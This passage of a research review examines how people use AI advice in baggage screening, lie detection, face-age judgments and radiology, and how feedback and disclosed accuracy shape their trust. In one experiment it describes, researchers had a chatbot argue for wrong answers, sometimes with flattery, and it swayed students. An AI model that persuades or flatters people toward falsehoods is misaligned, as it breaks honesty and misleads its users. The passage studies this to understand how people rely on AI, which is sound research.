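Participants also made little use of the aid's graded evidence. In two of the experiments, the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence, and in the other it gave only a colour. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 in the first of the two experiments with numbers and by 0.55 in the colour-only experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants may have made little use of the numbers because they had to work out for themselves what the numbers meant.

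People did even worse when the task looked more like real screening. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched coloured X-ray images for a knife, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Their performance was closest to the coin-flip rule, the least efficient of those tested. Under that rule, the team's hit rate is halfway between the person's and the aid's, so if the person finds fewer knives than the aid, the team will too.

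Performance was similar across three versions of the experiment, which varied when the advice appeared, how sure participants could be about the target, and how common targets were. The match with the coin-flip rule shows how much accuracy people lost, but it does not mean they chose at random, since different ways of deciding can produce the same d′.

### More reliable aids and larger losses

The gap between actual and ideal performance grows as aids improve. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the other two.

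Arithmetic explains much of this irony. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone could reach only about 85% by making ideal use of the 60% aid, but about 98% with the 96% aid. Ignoring the advice would leave them about one percentage point below ideal use with the poor aid and 14 points below with the good one. People therefore need no skill to make near-ideal use of a poor aid, since they can do so by ignoring it.

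*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extends this finding to task difficulty. In an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In both situations, people relied on the aid too little. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment similarly overrode a perfect AI on 15% of applications.

### Showing people where to look

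A red frame gives a screener more information than a bare recommendation because it shows which object to check. *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) compared the two in experiments with 60 people. Participants saw each bag for between a quarter of a second and three seconds, then decided whether it contained a knife and should be stopped. They worked without help, with an aid that marked a location with a red frame, and with an aid that advised them to stop or pass the bag.

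When the aids were 90% reliable, both improved sensitivity as viewing time increased, but the location aid helped more. Liechty also found that the location aid raised the level at which accuracy stopped improving with viewing time, but did not help people reach that level faster. This suggests that people used the mark to check a small area more reliably, which they could not do with advice that did not identify an object.

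The benefit disappeared when aids were only 60% reliable. This is unsurprising for stop-or-pass advice, since even an ideal user would gain very little from it at that reliability. Advice about location can also draw attention away from the real target, which stop-or-pass advice cannot do.

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 airport screeners and included 99 in the analysis. Each screener judged 534 images, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. A simulated explosives detector drew a frame around 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags that contained a gun or a knife, but the frame was around something else. A mixed group had 16 wrong alarms of each type.

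Screeners in both groups with misplaced frames missed knives more often, with a miss rate about eight percentage points higher. In the group with only misplaced frames, half of the knife images had a misplaced frame. If all the extra misses came from those images, a misplaced frame lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points. Guns are easier to recognise, and misplaced frames had a smaller and less consistent effect on their detection.

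One possible explanation is that people stop searching once they have examined and dismissed the framed object. This is a guess, because the experiment did not track eye movements and response times did not differ between the groups. The mixed group did no better on knives even though it saw half as many misplaced frames. Huegli and colleagues suggest that only the other group could learn that a wrong alarm always meant a weapon elsewhere in the bag.

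Misplaced frames are a problem at checkpoints where screeners can dismiss alarms. If staff searched every flagged bag by hand, they could still find the knife even when the frame was around the wrong object.

Screeners in the same experiment did much better with bombs. They found 90–93% of them, although the detector flagged only 75%, and they raised no more false alarms than it did. In the 2022 experiment, screeners with an aid that had the same 75% hit rate did far worse than the aid alone. The bombs in 2025 were not built into electronic devices, so screeners could recognise many that the detector missed. The detector's alarms were also right more often than those of the 2022 aid (60% against 26%). The 2025 experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether the detector helped screeners find bombs.

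### Graded alarms in a subway experiment

The form of the advice may matter more with some aids than with others. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated subway checks with aids that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants had nine seconds per image, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. Each participant used one level of reliability and three kinds of advice:

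- A binary alarm labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe".
- A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.
- An automated decision hid the bags that the aid judged safe, so the participant checked only the flagged ones.

With the binary alarm, people did better as the aid improved. Their d′ was about 70% higher than the aid's at the lowest reliability, 41% higher at the middle level and 11% higher at the top. With the graded alarm, people's performance peaked at 80% reliability. At 90%, their d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone and about 2.8 for people with the binary alarm.

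Zhou argues that the extra grades contribute little when an aid is almost always right, and may confuse people. But the 90% aid's grades were informative. It was expected to make ten mistakes in every 100 images, six of them among the 16 images labelled "Warning" or "Possible safe". People could therefore use the labels to see where their own effort was most likely to help. If the result is real, people failed to use good information, much as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did.

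The result should be replicated before anyone designs an alarm based on it, because Zhou analysed only 18 graduate students, six at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, reasoning that he had probably misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Excluding people for being less accurate than the aid makes teams look better relative to their aids.

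The experiment did not directly compare accuracy under automated decisions with accuracy under the other two kinds of advice, because participants working with automated decisions never saw the bags the aid had cleared. The 70% aid would let nine of every 30 forbidden items pass unseen, and the 90% aid would let three pass. Participants rated automated decisions low on faith when the aid was 70% or 80% reliable but preferred them at 90%, although most differences in the ratings could be due to chance.

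### Students and working screeners

Studies with students can show how inexperienced people combine their own judgement with advice, and are a cheap way to compare versions of an aid. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues gave some of their 120 psychology students an explanation of why the aid might fail. The explanation slowed those students but did not improve their detection. This result is a reason to test such explanations on screeners before adding them to training, though screeners may respond differently.

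Students are a poor guide to how much an aid will help trained staff. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, had 30 certified screeners and 31 students do the same search for guns and knives. Half of each group could use an aid that was 75% reliable. The screeners did better than the students, but the aid improved only the students' performance. With only about 15 people in each condition, the study could have missed a small benefit for screeners.

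Screeners nevertheless agreed with the aid more often than students did, both when it raised an alarm and when it was silent, although they did not report trusting it more. A screener who finds a gun without help will also agree with a correct alarm about it, so skilled people can have high compliance even if the aid does not influence them. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their decisions, whereas students used it to make theirs.

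The difference between the groups probably depends on whether people can recognise the target, not on their profession. Working screeners also gained a lot from good aids when searching for bare explosives, which are hard to recognise even after training. Student experiments rarely include explosives, because untrained people don't know what they look like in an X-ray. Similarly, Chavaillaz and colleagues used greyscale images because the colours in X-ray images mean nothing to novices.

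Even in experiments with working screeners, targets appear more often than at a checkpoint. CASRA estimates that real or simulated explosives appear in only 1–2% of the images screeners see at work, and nearly all of those are tests. At that rate, only about 4–8% of the current detector's alarms would be right, compared with 30% in the experiment with 122 screeners. Screeners who ignored half of the true alarms on bare explosives in that experiment might ignore even more at work, unless their employer required a search after every alarm.

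## Whether people find out how good the AI is

A screener who dismisses a true alarm may have misread the image, or may think the detector is worse than it is. More training on X-ray images would not correct a wrong opinion of the detector. People can judge how accurate a detector is from a published accuracy figure, from learning the right answers after they decide, or from the advice itself.

In the experiments so far, telling people how accurate an AI is has mainly helped when the AI was worse than they expected. When people learn the right answer after each decision (ground-truth feedback), they quickly change how much they trust a very good or very bad AI. They learn almost nothing about an AI's accuracy from its advice alone.

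### Disclosing the AI's accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 Americans an AI to help them spot liars, and told only half of them how accurate it was. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed who was genuine in each transcript. Then they saw the AI's guesses and decided, for each transcript, whether to keep their answer or switch.

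The guesses came from the language model GPT-4, which picked the genuine contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy across three groups of participants by choosing which transcripts to show them. Each group saw five transcripts, of which GPT-4 had solved one in the first group, two in the second and three in the third.

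| AI accuracy | Did participants know it? | Right alone | Switched to the AI's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

The switch rates here are shares of all decisions, including those where the participant already agreed with the AI. If participants' guesses were unrelated to the AI's, they would disagree with it about two-thirds of the time. They would then have switched in roughly 35% of disagreements when the AI's accuracy was hidden and 27% when it was disclosed.

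Hiding the AI's quality harmed the people with the worst AI, who lost 4.6 percentage points by using its recommendations. Those with the 40% AI lost 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. With the 60% AI, people gained about ten points whether or not they knew how good it was.

The reason seems to be that people expect too much of the weaker AIs. Participants who didn't know their AI's accuracy typically estimated that it had solved three of the five transcripts, whichever AI they had. That was correct for the best AI but far too high for the worst. Disclosure therefore showed users of the two weaker AIs that their AI was less accurate than they expected, and they switched less often.

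People who were told that the best AI was right 60% of the time still did not make full use of it. They could have matched its accuracy by always taking its answer, but they reached only 46.2%. On average, they were about 60% confident in their own guesses, although only 36.2% of those guesses were right. Someone with that much confidence would see no benefit in following an AI with 60% accuracy.

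The experiment has some weaknesses. Each AI is represented by only five transcripts, and the five assigned to the worst AI were also the hardest for people. Informed users of that AI happened to start out less accurate than uninformed users and ended up equally accurate, so the benefit of disclosure shows only in the change from first to final answers. An AI that is right 20% of the time is also unusual, because it does worse than chance in a three-way choice. Someone who knew this could rule out its answer and pick at random from the other two, which would be right 40% of the time, but the experiment only let people keep their own answer or take the AI's.

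### Learning from feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the AI's record was much more extreme. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. The researchers had told the adviser, usually a chatbot, which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

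In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer. The share of people who changed their answer is therefore a switch rate, and differences between the groups show what people had learned from the first four conversations.

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the right answer after every conversation. On the last question, 95% switched if the chatbot had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had never been right. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback, and the differences disappeared, with switch rates of 90%, 88% and 89%.

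Even the 61% is high for an adviser that had been wrong all four times. Each student had been very unsure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance. The chatbot persuaded significantly more than that, although the same students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

In Experiment 3, a stricter test, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. They had already answered the last question correctly with about 95% confidence, so every switch was a mistake. Some students talked to the chatbot as before, while others saw only a line stating which answer was correct, with no argument.

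| Advice | Feedback? | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer | No | 19% | 16% |

The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The rows for bare answers best reflect screening, where an aid usually gives a verdict with no supporting argument. People resisted bare answers far more than they resisted conversations, but in both cases the adviser's record affected only those who got feedback.

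Learning to trust a good adviser can also do harm. These students had correctly learned that the chatbot was reliable, and 67% of them then changed a right answer to follow its wrong advice. In a real system with a stable error rate, such losses would be an unavoidable part of following advice that is usually right. Here the chatbot's past accuracy did not predict whether its last answer was right, so the experiment measures what people believed about the chatbot but not whether that belief improved their decisions.

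Experiment 4 compared a chatbot with human advisers. Its 263 decision-makers were adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. On the last question, 90% switched if the chatbot had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that being right made little difference for human advisers because they often explained even correct answers badly.

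Feedback seems to work mainly by reducing the trust people start with. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the chatbot had any track record, 83% of those who disagreed with it switched. After it had given four correct answers, 90% did, which was not a significant rise. In Experiment 1, the switch rate fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth for the chatbot that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was never right.

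Jones and colleagues also pooled disagreements with the chatbot from all four experiments, using only first and last conversations. Across these 677 cases, people switched 81% of the time when the chatbot argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The difference was about one percentage point for someone who had been 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for someone who had been 90% sure. People can apparently tell a good argument from a bad one when they already have a firm view, which is when they least need advice.

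Screening differs from this task in several ways. The task used reasoning questions, and the chatbot was trying to persuade participants, sometimes with flattery. In the pooled conversations, participants switched more often when it flattered them. They earned nothing extra for being right. Five conversations were enough only because the records were so lopsided. Even the eight practice cases that Dell'Acqua's recruiters had are too few to tell an 85% accurate AI from a 75% accurate one.

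### Judging the AI by its advice alone

Without feedback, people can still notice how often the AI agrees with them. If a decision has two options and the errors of the person and the AI are unrelated, the expected rate of agreement is:

agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

Here h is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's. Someone who is right 62% of the time would agree with a 76% accurate AI in 56% of cases and with a 90% accurate AI in 60%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. An expert who is right 90% of the time would agree with the same two AIs in 71% and 82% of cases, which is easier to notice. The rate of agreement is therefore more useful for judging the AI if the person is already accurate and has less need of it, and even an expert must know their own accuracy to interpret it.

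Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) had an accuracy close to the lower of those human accuracies. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the procedure that produces the advice.) The 377 participants looked at photographs of 160 faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's judgment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. They received no feedback on any face.

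When estimates above 50% are counted as "over 21", people were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, and was more accurate than the final answers of 91% of participants.

People used the advice differently depending on what they already believed. The next table shows their average revisions and the revisions that Bayes' rule implies given the AI's true error rates.

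| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | Average change | Change under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | +29 points | +4 points |
| 45% | Over 21 | +8 | +24 |
| 80% | Over 21 | about 0 | +12 |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | −20 | −7 |
| 55% | Under 21 | −8 | −32 |
| 20% | Under 21 | about 0 | −14 |

People revised their judgments most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. They revised them little when they were unsure, although advice should count most then, and not at all when the AI agreed with them.

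The Bayesian column assumes that people's estimates are well founded and that the AI's evidence is independent of theirs. Both assumptions are probably false, because people are often overconfident and they judged the same photograph as the AI. A large revision after the AI contradicts someone may therefore be sensible. The small revisions by people who said they were unsure are harder to defend.

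One rule that fits this pattern better than a modified version of Bayes' rule is called weighted inertial updating. The person treats the advice as a claim that the probability lies beyond some threshold. If their estimate already does, they leave it alone. Otherwise they go part of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (threshold − old estimate)

Kovach and colleagues' reported averages imply that people moved about halfway towards 62% after "Over 21" and a little under a third of the way towards 31% after "Under 21". Individuals differed a good deal, and fewer than half of the participants showed a clear threshold of their own.

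People therefore gave less weight to "Under 21", although it was right 80% of the time, against 73% for "Over 21". After 160 faces, participants still thought "Over 21" was right more often. Those who were told nothing about the AI estimated that "Over 21" was right 65% of the time and "Under 21" 58%.

They also did not learn as they went along. People revised their estimates in much the same way from the first faces to the last, and their accuracy showed no clear trend. They may have followed the AI slightly less on the face after advice that looked wrong, but the effect was close to zero once the researchers controlled for other differences.

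Half of the participants were told before they began that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and each recommendation they saw came with the AI's accuracy for people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). They revised their estimates in almost the same way as the participants who weren't told. At the end, both groups were asked how often the AI had been right. The informed group said 68% on average, and the uninformed group said 67%.

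The lie-detection experiment suggests one explanation, that the AI's accuracy did not surprise people much. People who expect an AI to be right about two-thirds of the time have little reason to change their behaviour when they hear that it is right three-quarters of the time. The more detailed figures may also have misled them. These gave the AI's accuracy for each true age group, which a person looking at a new face doesn't know. They didn't show how often each recommendation was right. The AI was more accurate for people over 21, but its "Over 21" recommendations were right less often than its under-21 ones, because it said "Over 21" readily and so mislabelled many younger people. Airport screeners have the same problem if the airport publishes its detector's hit rate but not its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct.

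In Experiment 2 of Jones and colleagues, students without feedback noticed some of the mistakes. When they disagreed with the chatbot during the first four conversations, they switched to its answer 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right. Afterwards, they also rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often. Yet on the last question, they followed both chatbots equally.

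### A good or bad start

The first few cases could matter more than the rest if people form a lasting opinion early. Beck and colleagues tested this in their experiment with 2,784 people checking figures from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven further figures, four of which were wrong.

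The bad start had no meaningful effect. The two groups were about equally accurate on the last seven figures, and they accepted wrong figures and rejected correct ones at similar rates. A large effect would have been obvious in a sample of this size.

Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm opinions about AI or checked every figure afresh. Some may not have noticed how the task began, because they had to find the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. The result doesn't settle whether order matters elsewhere. In an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues cite, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more mistakes.

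Participants' general attitudes to AI were a better predictor of their accuracy. About 1,200 of them had filled in a questionnaire about these attitudes a week earlier. The more sceptical participants were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. But scepticism was bound to help in a task where four of the seven AI figures were wrong. With an AI that is right nine times out of ten, the same attitude could easily lower accuracy.

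### When the AI is worse than the person

An AI that is less accurate than its user is a good test of whether people learn how good the AI is, because following it blindly would lower the user's accuracy. In two studies with immediate feedback, people coped well with such an AI.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 online workers to identify everyday objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 answers such as "bear" or "bicycle". Each worker had one of three AIs, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. The AI's answer appeared with the image, with darker shading for answers in which the AI was more confident. Workers saw the correct answer after each of the 256 images.

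All three AIs improved people's accuracy, and the better the AI, the greater the improvement. People with the weakest AI were more accurate than either they or the AI alone, a result called complementarity. In all three groups, accuracy came close to what it would have been if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

That is far better than most results so far. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues attribute it partly to feedback, but this remains a guess because they had no group without feedback. The task was also unusually favourable. People are experts at recognising a bear, and with 16 options, a wrong suggestion often looks plainly wrong next to the picture. Screeners can't check a suggestion this way when deciding whether a bag contains an explosive.

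In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), people played a computer game where they drilled for oil on a map of 1,024 squares. They had 25 attempts per map and saw the payoff after each one. Most players had an aid that recommended where to drill next, and its accuracy changed from map to map. On its own, the worst aid would have scored a median of 33 points per attempt, the middle one 48 and the best 74. Unaided players outscored even the best aid on all three maps, though by only a point on two of them.

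Players with the three aids scored 70, 75 and 77 points. Players with the worst aid soon drilled about as far from its recommendations as if they had chosen squares at random, so in effect they ignored it. Players with the better aids stayed closer to the recommendations.

This happened even though the feedback was selective: players saw what a recommended square contained only if they drilled there. In the earlier models, selective feedback can stop a doctor or a hiring manager from ever learning how good an AI is. Neighbouring squares in the game had similar amounts of oil, so players could judge a recommendation from what they had found nearby, but a manager can't judge a rejected applicant from the performance of the next one on the list.

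Players distinguished between the aids less in what they said than in what they did. In a survey afterwards, the aids' median acceptance scores differed by less than five points out of 40. Solans and colleagues take this as a sign that users may be unable to detect a faulty system. Jones and colleagues found the opposite in their Experiment 2, where students' ratings reflected differences that their behaviour didn't. To find out whether staff have understood an AI's quality, an employer would need to look at their decisions as well as ask them.

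### What feedback would have to show

A person who learns only whether their final decision was right can't tell whether to credit themselves or the AI. To judge both, they need the right answer, the AI's recommendation and their own unaided answer to the same case. Many workplaces show the recommendation immediately, so people never give an unaided answer. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues turned the AI off for 16 images after every 48, which let people see how they did alone. An employer could do the same, or ask for a first answer before showing the AI's.

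Disagreements are the most useful cases because they are the only ones where it matters whether the person follows the AI. Suppose a recruiter is right about 72.3% of applicants, as in the earlier examples, and keeps a tally of who was right at each disagreement. If the AI is 85% accurate and its errors are unrelated to the recruiter's, there is a 95% chance that the AI will be ahead after about 17 disagreements, or roughly 50 applications. If the AI is 75% accurate, reaching the same chance takes about 560 disagreements, or some 1,400 applications. The software will probably have changed by then, but following the less accurate of the two would lower accuracy by less than three percentage points.

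Feedback also has to arrive while people can still connect it to a particular piece of advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and got their final score at the end. Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. The sample is small, but the same problem arises in hiring, where an employee may disappoint because of the AI's advice, the interviewer's judgement or a bad manager.

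When targets are rare, a single count of right and wrong answers is of little use, because nearly all cases are harmless and easy. A baggage screener needs separate counts for bags with and without a threat. If 1–2% of images contain a threat, it takes 2,500 to 5,000 images to collect 50 threats, and even then an estimate of the detector's hit rate could easily be off by six percentage points. The airport inserts most of these threats as test images, so it knows the right answer whether or not the screener stops the bag. If the detector's recommendations also appeared on the test images, the airport could use those images to show screeners how often they and the detector had been right.

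## Doctors and nurses given right and wrong AI advice

A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for years, so researchers who study how AI advice affects doctors use past cases with known outcomes. They can have the same person read the same case with and without AI, and can pick cases the AI got wrong or make up wrong advice themselves. This lets them measure the harm from a single wrong recommendation. Measuring it in a clinic would take a huge number of cases, because a good AI is seldom wrong.

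### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later, they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

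Forty of the women had cancer, and the AI had missed it in 14 of them. It had also wrongly marked something in 14 of the 20 healthy women. The AI was therefore right about only 32 of the 60 women, because the researchers had chosen so many of its mistakes. These are the readers' median results on those mistakes:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer when the AI had missed it | 71% | 39% |
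| Cleared the healthy woman when the AI had marked something | 21% | 39% |

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the first result as 32% higher sensitivity (hit rate) without AI. The difference was 32 percentage points, which is much larger than a 32% increase. A typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers without AI and five or six with it.

When the AI wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, readers still cleared more of these women with the AI than without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so when using the AI, which had marked three areas.

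So readers with the AI recalled fewer women of both kinds. Some of the drop could come from a general reluctance to recall anyone in the second round, whatever the AI displayed. All ten readers worked without the AI first, so the design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases again. Results for the 26 cancers that the AI did mark would help show whether readers were generally reluctant, because that would lower the hit rate there too.

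The readers' eye movements changed only slightly. For cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. For healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed almost half the cancers they could find alone. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

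By contrast, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI in an earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). They also looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The two studies are compatible because looking less at unmarked tissue is efficient if the AI has marked the cancer, but risks missing a cancer it hasn't marked.

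According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers want vendors to prioritise avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also don't want the number of marks to increase, because readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Lowering the AI's threshold would make it miss fewer cancers but add marks, so achieving both aims requires an AI with a higher d′.

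### Wrong suggestions and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing how suspicious a breast image is. They believed an AI was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

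The last column below is a calculation from the averages in the two columns before it.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

When the AI suggested the correct grade, radiologists at all three experience levels rejected it about a fifth of the time. The most experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but their overall score only matched the 70% that anyone would get by accepting every suggestion.

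The drop from about 80% to 20% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so the size of each effect is unknown. For example, if the less experienced radiologists would have graded 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans with and without AI. The AI had wrongly marked some of the scans. For those scans, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. False marks can therefore mislead inexperienced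 readers, even though they did not sway the veteran mammogram readers.

Small errors in AI advice also misled specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's grades up or down by one category. When radiologists saw the altered grade first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they judged the case before seeing the grade, they switched from a correct answer to the altered one in 33.9%.

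Those two rates are relevant to the common advice, which Pesapane and colleagues also suggest, that doctors should record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The first rate measures how often radiologists followed wrong advice, so it can include mistakes they would have made anyway, yet it was barely higher than the second. Recording an opinion first therefore seemed to give little protection here.

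Both rates roughly halved, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas its grade was based on. Familiarity with the cases may explain part of the improvement, because the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms.

### Why an accurate AI did not help with chest X-rays

Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that showing the AI's confidence might prevent such mistakes. Radiologists in a much larger experiment saw the AI's confidence, but on average they did not benefit from the AI.

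In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read 50 or 60 of them. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions or both. The AI, an academic algorithm from 2019, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

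For each finding, radiologists rated how likely it was on a slider from 0 to 100%, with ranges labeled by words such as "unlikely" and "possible". They also said whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, an abnormal opacity in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or the area around it.

Many of these findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues counted a finding as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results held when the researchers used other definitions or only clear-cut cases.

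The AI agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions brought radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the panel's verdict. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure themselves, and got worse where they had been confident that the finding was absent. Reduced effort probably doesn't explain the losses, because they spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had the AI.

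To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probabilities for the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers fitted this equation to the results:

log odds with AI = b × log-likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds without AI

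An ideal radiologist would have b = 1 and d = 1 if the likelihood ratio counted only what the AI added to their own reading. The slider gives the log odds directly, but the researchers had to estimate the AI's likelihood ratio from how often each finding was present at different AI predictions. Any single reading contains random error, so they also used other radiologists' readings of the same patient to correct for it.

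They estimated the likelihood ratio in different ways. One version treated the AI's prediction as entirely new evidence, while the others allowed for what the radiologist had already seen in the X-ray. The first version fitted radiologists' behaviour far better. In it, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and double-counted the information they shared with it. The value of b is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for people answering questions with chatbots.

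With these weights, a helpful error and a harmful error can arise together. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding and a radiologist estimates a 30% chance that a particular patient has it.

- If the AI's prediction is 2%, the radiologist goes down to about 23%. With independent evidence, the right answer would be about 7%. The radiologist moves in the right direction but not nearly far enough.
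- If the AI's prediction is 30%, the radiologist goes up to about 40%, although the AI has merely agreed. A prediction of 30% looks like evidence for the finding because it is above the 10% base rate. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, the radiologist has already counted that evidence and should stay at 30%.

Underweighting the AI can't explain the losses by itself. With d at 1, someone who gave correctly measured AI evidence too little weight would change their mind only when an ideal reasoner would, and so would never decide worse than alone. The losses require double-counting, and Agarwal and colleagues found a sign of this in the data. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

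Radiologists revised downwards when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This rules out the possibility that they only ever revise upwards, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis.

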